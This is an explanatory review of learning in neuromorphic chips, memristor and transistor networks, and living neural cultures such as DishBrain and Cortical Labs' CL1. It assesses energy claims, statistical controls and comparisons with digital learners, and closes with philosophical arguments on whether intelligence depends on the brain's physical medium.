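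The task was to recognise 40 kinds of object in short videos from a robotics dataset. A pretrained network running on a graphics processor turned each image into 1,280 numbers as input for the Loihi 2 chip. On the chip, the neuron whose stored pattern best matches the numbers spikes first and silences the others, and its label is the prediction. If no stored pattern matches well enough, an unused neuron stores the new pattern. The researchers compared the chip with an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. Each step in the table is one prediction and one update.

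| Method | Hardware | Accuracy after 25 videos per category | Time per step | Energy per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored patterns | Loihi 2 | 90.0% | 0.33 ms | 0.05 mJ |
| Stored patterns | Jetson main processor | 93.0% | 0.54 ms | 3.52 mJ |
| Stored patterns | Jetson graphics processor | 93.0% | 1.39 ms | 9.15 mJ |
| Rehearsal of saved examples | Jetson graphics processor | 90.8% | 2.41 ms | 17.04 mJ |
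| Statistical classifier (SLDA) | Jetson graphics processor | 96.2% | 2.15 ms | 20.17 mJ |

The first three rows are the fairest test of the hardware because they use essentially the same algorithm. Loihi 2 used 70 times less energy than the Jetson's main processor and 183 times less than its graphics processor, but was only 1.6 and 4.2 times faster, respectively. It performed more than six times as many operations as the Jetson, so the saving did not come from doing less arithmetic. Hajizada and colleagues attribute the saving to low-power operations that take place next to the memory. Learning from one example at a time also suits graphics processors poorly, and the Jetson's spent most of each step launching the calculation. The gap would probably be smaller on a task that allowed large batches.

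Because of current software, a pattern on the chip never changes after a neuron has stored it, and a wrong prediction only leads another neuron to store another pattern. The full three-factor rule, which would keep adjusting each pattern, runs only in simulation. The figures leave out the network that prepares the images. Even in a compact 8-bit form, this network uses 6.7 millijoules per image on the Jetson's graphics processor, not counting idle power, compared with 1.15 for the learning step. Removing the learning step would therefore save only about 15% of the combined energy.

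Another digital design, SpiNNaker2, can simulate more than 150,000 spiking neurons on one chip. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) reports that the chip performs up to 2.7 trillion 8-bit operations per joule on ordinary deep networks, or about 0.4 picojoules each. That is below Fischer and colleagues' rough figure of 1 picojoule for graphics processors, but far from a thousandfold saving. The SpiNNaker2 figure is also for running networks, not training them.

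BrainScaleS-2 is an analog spiking chip. It uses circuits whose physical voltages behave like a neuron's, only faster, instead of calculating those voltages. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes its array of 512 such circuits, which work in pairs when the weights can be negative, leaving 256 usable neurons. A converter reads each voltage to 8 bits. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (2025) describes connecting several chips, which a larger network would need.

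Arrays of memristors, the memory devices commonly used in crossbars, have mostly run networks that researchers trained on computers. Changing a memristor takes a lot of energy and wears it out, and controllers usually have to apply a pulse, check the result and repeat. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) replaces this cycle with single pulses of less than 1 volt. It uses learning rules from the Forward-Forward family, in which each layer learns to respond differently to correct and incorrect examples, so no error signal has to travel backwards through the network. A single layer learned entirely on the chip. The updates used 460 times less energy than the usual pulse-and-check method, and training used 46% more energy than running the network without learning.

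### Mismatch, drift and scale

Small differences between components affect every update in a self-training analog network. In *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks*, Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2025) trained the transistor network on two tasks in turn. A perfect network would have found and kept settings that suited both, but the real network's settings kept drifting while it trained on one task, until it did badly on the other.

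The researchers traced the drift to a constant bias in each learning circuit. An error of about 5 millivolts in one component can raise or lower a gate voltage by 2.3 volts per second even when there is nothing to learn. In the two-transistor example, the learning signals start at about 24 and −31 volts per second, so the bias has little effect at first. But the signals shrink as the output approaches its target, and when the output is still about 6 millivolts short, the lower transistor's signal is no larger than the bias.

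Their remedy, overclamping, nudges the output by the same large amount every time and shortens the learning period as the error shrinks, so the signal stays well above the bias. In tests, the real network had to sort eight points into two groups. With overclamping it made no mistakes, even on closely spaced points, where the usual method did badly. Overclamping doesn't require better components or a digital model of the circuit.

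A network can also lose what it has learned. The capacitors in the transistor network lose their charge, and Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues expect future versions to need digital storage at each connection. The memristor array, by contrast, kept its accuracy for at least a month.

Making the hardware larger is a harder problem. According to *Target-Clamped Contrastive Learning in Nonlinear Resistive Networks with Monotone Elements* (2026), self-learning hardware has so far consisted of small prototypes that perform toy tasks. Pandey and colleagues used detailed circuit simulations to test larger versions of the transistor network. A simulated network of 1,247 transistors correctly classified 98.1% of 360 small images of digits, compared with about 96% for linear classifiers. With realistic mismatch and measurement noise, its accuracy was 96.9%. Mismatch more than ten times the normal level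 did little harm to a network that had already learned.

Their largest network, with 13,664 transistors, learned to predict the next word from up to seven previous ones. Its vocabulary had only 122 entries, and a conventional language model had already turned each into a list of numbers. When it chose words with little randomness, every sentence it generated was grammatical, and 57% were not in its training data. The network is still very small compared with large language models, which have billions of weights. When Momeni and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, no method of training physical networks had matched the scale and performance of backpropagation.

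### Is any of this new in kind?

Pandey and colleagues produced all their results on a single desktop computer, so a digital machine can learn whatever their largest circuit can, by simulating it. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 are themselves digital, so another digital machine could in principle reproduce their behaviour exactly.

Wright and colleagues' digital model could not predict the crystal in their optical experiment well enough to train it, but this does not make the experiment an exception. A digital network can learn to identify vowels without imitating that particular crystal. Wright and colleagues themselves warn that comparing a device with a simulation of it overstates the device's advantage.

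Learning on this hardware uses less energy, is sometimes faster, and is more practical during use. An ordinary processor can change its weights between any two inputs, as the "Super-Turing" circuit does, but it needed 70 times as much energy to do so in the Loihi 2 experiment. That difference could determine whether a battery-powered robot keeps learning after it leaves the factory.

The size of these gains may depend on what engineers try to copy. Laydevant and colleagues argue that neuromorphic engineers too often start from an idealised neuron and force a device to imitate it, which takes extra circuitry and restricts how the device can operate. They propose starting from what the device does naturally and borrowing from biology only principles that do not depend on cells. Their example is the silicon retina, an early light-sensing chip. The eye's response to brightness is roughly logarithmic,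 as is a transistor's natural response, so the designers could copy it easily. The chip coped with a wide range of brightness and also emphasised the edges in an image, which nobody had designed it to do.

Some of the Loihi 2 measurements support this view. Limiting learning to once per image, instead of once in each of the chip's 20 time steps, made the whole process 5.6 times faster. Updating only the winning neuron, which seems economical and brain-like, saved no time because the learning engine reads every synapse anyway. The self-training transistor networks support the view even better. They have no spikes, and they reach their answers because currents in a circuit settle into a pattern that wastes little power.

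But a device's natural behaviour may not be very useful. The metal plate's 87% on handwritten digits is close to what the best linear classifier achieves, and Wright and colleagues did not show that the plate would save energy. Momeni and colleagues add that when a device does not copy the operations of a digital network, it is often unclear which physical features would let it learn any function at all. Engineers therefore have to test each material by building and training a device from it. Fischer and colleagues compared materials from memristors to living tissue and found none that was best on every measure.

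## Do living neurons in a dish learn, and do they need less data?

Engineers have to devise learning rules for memristors and transistors, but living neurons already have their own. The difficulty is directing their plasticity towards a task. Experimenters cannot set the strength of a synapse, so they can only send in pulses, count the spikes that come out, and look for a stimulation pattern that makes the tissue reorganise itself usefully. Several teams report that this works, and some also report that the neurons learn from less experience than artificial neural networks do.

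### A game played through electrodes

Most of these experiments use a closed loop, in which a culture's own activity affects what it senses next.

1. A computer runs a simple game and encodes its current state as electrical pulses at certain electrodes.
2. The neurons respond, and other electrodes detect their spikes.
3. The computer compares the number of spikes in different regions of the dish and treats the most active region as the culture's choice of action.
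4. The game advances by one step.
5. If the action went well, the computer sends the culture ordered pulses. If it went badly, the computer sends random ones.

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*) built such a system, called DishBrain, at the Melbourne company Cortical Labs. About a million cells, grown from mouse embryos or human stem cells, controlled the paddle in a one-player version of the video game Pong. A computer signalled the ball's position relative to the paddle by choosing which of eight electrodes to pulse, and it raised the pulse rate from 4 to 40 per second as the ball came closer. Every 10 milliseconds it compared the activity of two sets of "motor" regions in the culture and moved the paddle up or down.

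A culture has no obvious reason to hit a ball, so Kagan and colleagues based the feedback on the free energy principle, a theory developed by their co-author Karl Friston, which holds that living systems act to keep their sensations predictable. After a hit, all eight electrodes fired together in a regular burst lasting a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, then four seconds of no stimulation, and then a new ball moving in a random direction. If neurons avoid unpredictable input, they should come to hit the ball more often. The researchers also mention a less theoretical explanation, in which regular bursts stabilise the connections that produced a hit and random pulses disrupt those that produced a miss.

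### Whether the cultures improved

The main experiment covered 399 sessions, most of them 20 minutes long. In the control sessions, the paddle's movements came from a dish of nutrient fluid without cells, from living cultures that received no information about the ball, or from computer-generated noise. The dish without cells was an important check because in early tests the system sometimes recorded its own stimulation as spikes. The team solved this by ignoring signals from the motor regions whenever the computer sent a pulse.

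Only the living cultures that received the game signals improved. Their rallies were longer in the last 15 minutes than in the first five, with a *t* value of 10.44 for human cells and 6.15 for mouse cells. Dividing the human *t* value by the square root of the number of human sessions (138) gives an average improvement of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. These cultures also missed fewer first balls and had more rallies of over three hits.

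The result is less certain than its small *p* values suggest. The 138 human-cell sessions came from only 11 cultures, and repeated sessions with the same culture are not independent. The human-cell cultures also started out playing worse than the controls, so part of their improvement was catching up, although they did finish ahead of every control group.

A second experiment varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual ordered and random pulses, others received silence after a miss, and a third group received no feedback, with the ball bouncing off the back wall after a miss. All three groups received signals about the ball's position, but only the first improved over time, so the position signals alone were not enough.

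The experiments still lack a control in which the stimulation is unconnected to the game, which Kagan and colleagues suggest for future work. If a culture received another culture's hits and misses as feedback and still improved, the bursts themselves would be changing its activity in a helpful way, and the improvement would not show that it had learned from the consequences of its actions. Cultures also seemed to start learning again from scratch in each session, and the researchers found no robust improvement from day to day.

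### The dispute over "sentience"

The paper's title caused more argument than its data. Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a definition that does not require feeling. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter with 30 authors, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) set out to explain why many scientists had reacted negatively to the article. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used the word in the deflationary, technical sense found in the literature on the free energy principle. They proposed that papers in the field include glossaries.

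A definition this broad arguably covers the self-training transistor networks too, so it cannot distinguish living learners from electronic ones. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre (2022) that the results were "super cool" but no surprise, and described them as simple circuit responses. That description is compatible with learning. The dispute was about what to call the behaviour and does not affect the measurements.

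### Seventy games against three algorithms

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared the DishBrain cultures with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which train an artificial neural network using rewards. One, the deep Q-network, learns to predict how much reward will eventually follow each possible action. The other two, A2C and PPO, directly adjust the probability of taking each action.

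A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the researchers limited each algorithm to 70. They repeated the training 150 times with different random starting points. Under this limit, the cultures had the longest average rallies, and only their rallies became significantly longer with practice. The algorithms did better on some other measures. For example, when given only the ball's position, A2C finished with a higher share of long rallies than the cultures of human neurons.

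The cultures' lead over the algorithms depends on the limit of 70 rallies. When Khajehnejad and colleagues let the algorithms practise for tens of thousands of games, all three overtook the cultures. A computer can run simulated games much faster than real time, so the cultures' advantage would matter little in a simulation. It could matter for a robot that has to learn from physical events, because those happen no faster for a processor than for a neuron.

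Equal numbers of rallies did not mean equal information, however. The researchers tried three kinds of input for the algorithms:

- In the first, the algorithm received the difference between two successive 40-by-40-pixel images, so it had to learn to interpret 1,600 numbers in 70 rallies. A paddle that was not moving disappeared from the picture.
- The second used four coordinates for the ball and paddle, but again supplied only the change since the previous frame. That shows how the ball and paddle are moving and not where they are. A ball rising just beside the paddle and one rising far below it produce the same numbers.
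- The third gave the ball's position on the screen without the paddle's. The cultures' signals gave the ball's position relative to the paddle, which is exactly what a player needs.

The algorithms did worse as their input became sparser, and Khajehnejad and colleagues credit the cultures with managing on so little. A simpler explanation is that the algorithms were missing information. A program that knew whether the ball was above or below the paddle could play well after discovering only one rule, which is to move towards the ball. The experiment does show that the cultures improved within 70 rallies, but it is poor evidence that they need less data than a digital learner with the same information.

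### A search through 1,296 settings

*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better matched comparison. The team, from Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute, used 26 cultures of human neurons in CL1 units, Cortical Labs' self-contained devices for keeping a culture alive and connecting it to software.

The cultures had to find food on a 6-by-6 grid. At each step the agent could move forward, turn left or turn right. Its sensor gave one of three readings, depending on whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. Finding the food earned 2 points and hitting a wall lost 0.2. Any other step earned or lost a small amount, depending on whether the smell grew stronger or weaker.

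In the final arrangement, a group of electrodes in the middle of the dish pulsed together at a rate that represented the reading. With a range of 4 to 40 pulses per second, for example, "left" was 4, "ahead" was 22 and "right or behind" was 40. The three regions that represented the actions were equally far from the middle. The electronics did not link particular rates to particular regions, so any link had to form in the tissue.

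Nobody knew which pulses would work, so the researchers varied six settings: the lowest and highest pulse rates, the strength and width of each pulse, and two that controlled the pace of the game. They tested all 1,296 combinations on 16 cultures in games of 30 steps and kept 64. They then ran each of the 64 four times on ten other cultures, either for 150 steps without a break or for five episodes of 30 steps with two-minute rests between them. Twelve combinations gave consistent improvement over the controls. The search took about 4,000 hours of play.

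Zhou and colleagues compared the cultures with a deep Q-network that had eight units in its hidden layer. They tuned the network by trying about 9,500 combinations of its settings, and compared the same top fraction of settings for the cultures and the network. With equal numbers of steps, the cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the network in the unbroken games and 1.25 times as much in the games with rests. The network needed at least four times as many episodes to match the score the cultures reached after five. With up to 1,000 episodes, it levelled off at about 75% of the maximum score.

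### Learning, luck and drift

Zhou and colleagues tested for learning more directly by measuring how often a culture's action matched its sensor reading, such as turning left when the food was on the left. Random actions would match 33% of the time. The table shows the results for games with rests.

| Runs | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of settings | 39% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 53% |
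| Best 10% of settings | 35% | 35% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
| Worst 1% of settings | 21% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Best 1%, action regions shuffled | 32% | 33% | 33% | 32% | 29% |
| Fluid without cells | 7% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

In the best 1%, the whole rise came in the last episode, since the fourth was no better than the first. The percentages are consistent with about 390 decisions per episode, or roughly 13 runs, which is a small sample. The best 10% improved more steadily, but by only 7 percentage points.

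The larger problem is that the researchers picked the best settings by their scores in the same runs the table describes, and some runs will do well by luck. Among runs of 150 random choices, the top 1% would average about 44% correct, while the best group here averaged 40% over its five episodes. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Zhou and colleagues ranked the settings by game score and combined results from several cultures. Even so, an average above 33% is weak evidence of learning.

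Luck of this kind does not explain the rise, since it is as likely to come early in a run as late, but drift might. The firing of a living culture changes over time, and in some runs it will happen to drift towards responses that suit the game and in others away from them. Ranking the runs afterwards would then put those with favourable drift at the top and those with unfavourable drift at the bottom. The gap between them would tend to widen over time, as it does in the table from the second episode onwards. Zhou and colleagues instead interpret the decline in the worst group as real adaptation that did not help with the task.

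The controls rule out some explanations but not this one. The fluid without cells matched the reading less than 10% of the time, so the electronics alone cannot play the game, but this fluid doesn't drift as neurons do. Another baseline replayed recordings of spontaneous activity, and the best cultures scored 3.6 and 5.6 times as high as this baseline. Because a recording cannot respond to the pulses, this comparison does not distinguish learning from simply responding to them.

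For the shuffled control, the researchers took the recordings of the best runs and reassigned the three actions to different regions. The matches fell to about the level of guessing. But the researchers had chosen these runs for doing well with the original assignment, so the matches would have fallen even if the runs had just been lucky. One shuffle is still informative. When the researchers swapped only left and right, the match rate still rose, from 33% to 41%. So the improvement was mostly in when the agent moved forward, and much less in which way it turned.

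The best way to guard against selection bias is to choose settings in one set of runs and measure them in another. Zhou and colleagues partly did this. They chose 64 settings using the first 16 cultures, and those settings then produced improvement in ten others. But they picked the final 12, and the best 1%, after seeing the second set of scores. A fresh test of those 12 settings, with some cultures receiving feedback unrelated to their actions, would show how much of the improvement is learning.

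### What a nine-entry table could do

Zhou and colleagues excluded the simplest digital learners, including those that store what they learn in a table, calling them "insufficient for capturing the complex learning dynamics" of biological and artificial neural networks. That is reasonable for a study of how networks learn, but a test of whether living neurons need less data should compare them with whichever program learns this task in the fewest steps.

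The sensor has three readings and the agent has three actions, so a table needs only nine entries. Each entry can record the reward and the next reading that usually follow when the agent takes that action after that reading. The next reading matters because the smell depends only on distance, so a turn brings no reward by itself. The table soon shows that turning left when the food is on the left leads to "ahead", and that moving forward from "ahead" brings a reward.

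A program learning this task with a table would need about 16 steps on average to try all nine combinations of sensor reading and action once, and about 43 to try each of them three times, compared with the 150 steps the cultures had. These figures assume that the food is equally likely to be in front, behind, left or right, so that the sensor reads "ahead" a quarter of the time, "left" a quarter and "right or behind" half. They also assume that the program always chooses the action it has tried least often for the current reading.

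After those 43 steps, the program could make good choices for the remaining 107. After three tries, it might occasionally be wrong about which way to turn when the food is on the right or behind, but this would matter little because turning either way eventually brings the food in front. In the real game each reading depends on the previous move, so the true numbers would be somewhat different, but even if the program needed twice as long, it would finish exploring well within the cultures' 150 steps. The deep Q-network needed at least 20 episodes, or 600 steps, to match the score that the cultures reached after five episodes.

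The eight-unit network was therefore a slow learner for this task. To match the cultures, it also used each experience once and then discarded it, whereas a standard deep Q-network stores its experiences and learns from them repeatedly. A table has an advantage over a culture because it receives three distinct symbols, while the neurons have to tell pulse rates apart and route the response to the right region. But the deep Q-network had the same advantage and still lost to the cultures. A different kind of digital learner, such as a table, would probably beat them by a wide margin.

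Matching by number of steps also leaves out a large difference in time. At the best settings, a culture took 2 to 4 seconds per step, plus feedback that lasted twice as long, so the 150 steps took 15 to 30 minutes, not counting rests. A processor using a table or a small network can run 150 steps of such a game in a fraction of a second.

### The power that keeps neurons alive

Papers on neural cultures often mention how little energy brains use. Zhou and colleagues measured the power needed to keep a culture alive and connected. Over two days, 67 CL1 units drew a median of 22.7 watts each, and nine out of ten readings were above 18 watts. The researchers compared this with a figure of 579 to 641 watts for a typical workstation with a graphics processor.

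The neurons themselves use almost none of the power these systems use. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and runs on up to 20 watts. At that rate, the 200,000 neurons in one of the larger cultures would need about 50 millionths of a watt. The equipment around them uses roughly half a million times as much. Most of the cultures also needed someone to change their nutrient fluid every day.

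For this task, a culture should be compared with a microcontroller rather than a workstation. If the deep Q-network's only input is the sensor reading, it has just 43 adjustable numbers, and a microcontroller that draws a small fraction of a watt could train it. A culture therefore currently uses more power than a digital system that can learn the same game. The power overhead per neuron would shrink if one unit could support and use many more neurons, as a body does. Zhou and colleagues decline to compare energy per operation, because nobody knows how to count a culture's operations.

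### Tissue that learns and tissue that filters

In both the Pong and the grid experiments, the rules for encoding and decoding stay fixed during play, so any lasting change in behaviour has to come from the tissue. Many other experiments with living neurons instead use reservoir computing, in which researchers feed a signal into a complicated physical system and train an ordinary digital classifier to interpret the response. The physical system is useful if it mixes the input in a way that makes it easier to classify, as the metal plate did in Wright and colleagues' experiment, even if the system itself learns nothing. Khajehnejad and colleagues point out that when such a setup gets better at a task, the improvement typically comes from the digital classifier, whether or not the synapses have also changed.

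News reports seldom make this distinction. McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, describes human forebrain organoids about a millimetre wide that processed touch signals from Braille characters with up to 83% accuracy. University of Bristol researchers converted a touch sensor's output into pulses, delivered them to the organoids and trained a classifier to identify the letter from the spikes that followed. Accuracy averaged 61% with one organoid and rose to 83% when the responses of three were combined. The classifier identified the letters. The organoids only filtered its input and received no feedback about right and wrong answers.

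When an organoid is used as a filter, each letter reaches it as a particular pattern of pulses, which a classifier could read directly. The organoid contributes something only if the classifier does better, or needs fewer examples, with the organoid's spikes than with the original pulses.

A drug that blocks plasticity can help show whether the tissue in such a system is learning. In *Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence* (2023), Hongwei Cai and colleagues used an organoid with a trained classifier to identify speakers from recordings of vowels. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% over two days of exposure to the sounds, but it did not improve when they added the drug. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from changes in the tissue, although a digital program still gave the answers.

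Pole-balancing is closer to the Pong experiment. In *Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids* (2026), Ash Robbins and colleagues connected organoids made from mouse cells to a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. Pulses signaled the pole's angle to the organoid, and its spikes pushed the cart left or right. The researchers also trained the organoid with bursts of high-frequency stimulation. In some sessions they chose the stimulation sites at random, and in others a reinforcement-learning program chose them based on which had worked before. Most organoids balanced the pole better when the program chose the sites than with random bursts or no bursts.

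The comparison with random bursts is a strength, because it shows that stimulation in general was not enough. But both the organoid and the program learn in this system, since the organoid changes in response to the bursts while the program learns which bursts produce useful changes. The result is good evidence that experimenters can shape organoid tissue towards a goal, but less clear evidence that the tissue finds the solution from its own experience. Any estimate of how much data the system needs also has to include the data that the program used.

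### Fifteen cultures at once

In October 2026 Cortical Labs presented HIVE, which links 15 CL1 units, at a Washington conference on organoid intelligence. According to MATR's *Linking 15 Biological Computers Surpasses Conventional AI Performance* (2026), a news summary, linking seven units raised accuracy in recognising symbols from 80% to 99%. In a navigation task the linked system scored about 70%, compared with 40% for the best single unit and 32% for a deep Q-network.

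The gain in recognising symbols could come from simple voting. Suppose seven units each choose correctly between two symbols 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote would then be right about 97% of the time, although no unit had learned anything from the others. With more symbols, the wrong votes would be more scattered and the group's choice would be right even more often. Seven mediocre digital classifiers would improve in the same way if they made different mistakes. Voting is still useful for living cultures, which vary widely from one dish to the next.

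Qué!'s *Cortical Labs conecta 15 minicerebros neuronales en una mente colmena* (2026), a Spanish news article, describes the AI program that HIVE reportedly beat as "diminuta", or tiny. MATR does not give the program's size or how much practice it had, and both affect the result. The small network in Zhou and colleagues' grid game eventually reached 75% of the maximum score, so the program's 32% in the HIVE test may only mean that it had little practice. Fifteen CL1 units would draw about 340 watts at the median rate. Experimenters could test whether linked cultures learn something together by comparing HIVE with the same 15 cultures learning separately, with their outputs combined by vote at the end.

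## Does the brain's intelligence depend on what the brain is made of?

Neural cultures are too small and simple to show whether human-level intelligence requires living cells. Whole brains are better evidence, because neuroscientists have measured how many of a brain's physical details affect its signals. But according to the best-known philosophical argument about minds and materials, such details do not matter.

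### Putnam's octopus

In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that each type of mental state is a type of brain state.

1. If pain is one particular physical and chemical state, every creature in pain must be in that state.
2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses probably all feel pain, though their brains differ greatly. An extraterrestrial might feel it without having any neurons.
3. These creatures are very unlikely to share one physical state that occurs only when they are in pain.
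4. Pain is therefore probably a functional state. What makes a state pain is its role, such as following from injury and leading to avoidance.

The same reasoning applies to learning and memory. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that this reasoning relies on a broad description of minds but a detailed description of brains. Human pain and octopus pain count as the same state only if we ignore many differences between them, and the two brains might also share a state if we described them as broadly. Piccinini similarly warns, in a passage that Chirimuuta quotes, that many different things will fit a description if it is general enough, but only trivially.

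The octopus is also weak evidence about whether silicon can support a mind. Its neurons fire spikes and release chemicals as human neurons do, so the comparison suggests only that a mind does not need human anatomy.

Piccinini argues that computation in the brain is medium independent. Neurons that respond to light, sound and touch all seem to carry information in the rate and timing of their spikes, and any material that can produce brief events at chosen times could carry the same information. He and Neal Anderson add that artificial neural networks already reproduce some of the brain's visual processing.

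The argument requires that only spikes matter to the computation. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) objects that nobody has shown this. Neurotransmitters, the chemicals that neurons release at synapses, might also carry the information being processed. Digestion depends on its medium because it consists of particular reactions between particular molecules, and some of the brain's work might be similar. In that case, either some of what the brain does would not be computation, some computation would depend on its medium, or existing mathematical theories of computation would not describe the brain.

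### How much happens inside one neuron

The simplest common model of a neuron, called integrate-and-fire, adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time, and fires a spike when the total crosses a threshold. A real neuron receives its inputs on branches called dendrites, where the inputs can interact before reaching the cell body. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured how much these interactions matter by training artificial networks to imitate a neuron.

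A network with a single hidden unit predicted the spikes of an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses almost perfectly from the previous 80 milliseconds of input. Ordinary fully connected networks failed to imitate a detailed simulation of a rat's pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every moment in time, succeeded with seven layers of 128 units. It explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. Given a random millisecond with a spike and a random millisecond without one, it rated the one with the spike higher 99.1% of the time. The version of the paper published in 2021 reported that five to eight layers were needed.

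Most of the difficulty in imitating the simulated cell came from its NMDA receptors, which let current in only when the voltage around them is already raised. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on the activity of nearby synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors, a network with one hidden layer could imitate the cell. According to ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, published by the researchers' own institute, the result makes each cortical neuron equivalent to about 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons.

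That figure partly reflects the kind of network they used. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that four layers did almost as well as seven. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) imitated the same simulated cell with a model designed to resemble a neuron. The model has memory values that fade at different speeds and a small network that updates them. A second version first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic branch might. The table shows how many adjustable numbers each model needed to predict the cell's spikes about equally well.

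| Model | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | about 266,000 |
| Leaky memory neuron | about 53,000 |
| Leaky memory neuron with branches | about 8,000 |

So more than 99.9% of the original network's numbers were unnecessary for a model with a suitable structure. Some of the complexity was necessary, though, since the leaky memory neuron still needed 10 to 20 memory values, far more than most neuron models have, and did much worse without its hidden layer.

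The answer also depends on how exact the imitation has to be. *Dendrites and Efficiency* recounts that in 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel predicted a model neuron's average firing rate with a network of only two layers. Beniaguev and colleagues predicted single spikes to the millisecond, but a brain that used only average rates would gain nothing from that precision.

Human neurons seem to be more complex than those of rats. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) report that a simulated human cell from the upper layers of the cortex can generate about 25 separate NMDA-based spikes in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. At every depth tested, artificial neural networks also imitated the human cell less accurately than the rat cell.

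### Exclusive-or in a dendrite

A neuron that only adds its inputs and applies a threshold cannot compute exclusive-or (XOR). If inputs X and Y can each reach the threshold alone, the two together must exceed it. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite* explains that the earliest artificial networks failed at XOR for this reason, and that later ones solved it with an extra layer.

In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported that human dendrites could compute XOR without an extra layer of neurons. In brain tissue removed during surgery, they recorded a type of calcium spike that is largest when the input just reaches the threshold and shrinks as the input gets stronger. If inputs X and Y are each just strong enough, either one alone produces a spike, but both together produce little or no spike. Shapira and colleagues describe how one cell could combine logical operations, with XOR in the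 main upper dendrite, AND in other branches and OR at the cell body.

Gidon's team recorded the calcium spikes in real cells, but used a computer model to show that the spikes could compute XOR. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, a later modelling study, finds that this effect depends on calcium channels and the timing of the inputs. No one knows whether people's brains use the effect during any task.

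XOR is also easy to build from simpler parts. One artificial neuron can detect that at least one input is on, a second can detect that both are on, and a third can subtract the second signal from the first. The dendrite does in one cell what would otherwise take three artificial neurons, which saves space and perhaps energy but does not add a new function.

### Chemical signals and single cells that learn

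Neurons also communicate in ways that a record of their spikes would not show. In a paper that Chirimuuta summarises, the philosopher Rosa Cao points out that each neuron has a large set of chemical sensors. Many of the signals these sensors detect pass through glia, brain cells that neuroscientists often overlook because they do not fire spikes. Some of the reactions involved closely resemble metabolic reactions, so it is difficult to separate signalling from the processes that keep a cell alive.

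This evidence complicates a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. If each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did, the brain as a whole should behave as before. But to respond that way, a chip would have to detect, release and absorb dozens of substances as well as receive and send electrical pulses, and a device that did all this might have to be very like a cell. A chip needs these abilities only if it must work among living neurons. In a brain made entirely of chips, numbers could represent the chemical signals, if the machine could calculate them fast enough.

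Learning might also happen inside single cells. In the 1950s Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria into a dish of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats them. Afterwards the cells gathered on a clean wire, as if they had learned to associate it with food. Donald Jensen objected that bacteria left in the water could have attracted them. In 2021 Samuel Gershman and colleagues re-examined this and similar work and judged that critics had dismissed it too quickly. They proposed that neurons might also store memories in molecules inside the cell.

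If brains store some memories in molecules, a map of every synapse would leave out part of what a brain has learned. But nobody has identified the molecules or shown that ordinary human memories depend on them. A digital machine could in principle reproduce this kind of memory, since a program can give each simulated neuron extra stored values and a rule for changing them.

### Chirimuuta's resource argument

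Chirimuuta does not claim that a digital computer is in principle unable to do what the brain does. Her question is whether anyone could afford to build one that did. She calls a system practically medium independent if it meets two conditions:

1. There is a formal description of the system that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material.
2. That description is rich enough to account for all the functional capacities that researchers have observed in the system.

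Silicon and living cells are fundamentally different materials in the sense that a silicon system cannot feasibly reproduce all the abilities of a brain area. "Feasibly" here means with resources that people could realistically obtain, leaving aside speculative technology. Current neural-network models of brain areas are feasible to build, but they reproduce only a few of each area's abilities. A simulation of every relevant molecule might reproduce them all, but it would take far too much computing to be feasible.

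Her argument that the brain fails this test, which builds on Conrad's and Sarpeshkar's work, has five steps.

1. Using more of a material's own properties saves resources. An arm that is either up or down can signal one bit, but an arm held at one of eight distinguishable angles can signal three.
2. A system that could run in many materials has to leave most of these properties unused. It also has to spend resources on stopping them from interfering. *The case against medium independence* (2024), an earlier post by Chirimuuta, gives the example of building and running fans to keep a computer cool.
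3. Brains evolved under strict limits on energy. The human brain accounts for about 20% of the body's energy use at rest.
4. Evolution therefore probably produced brains that use a great many properties of living cells to process information.
5. A simple description of the brain would leave out properties that its abilities depend on, and a complete one would be too expensive to run in a fundamentally different material. The brain is therefore practically medium dependent.

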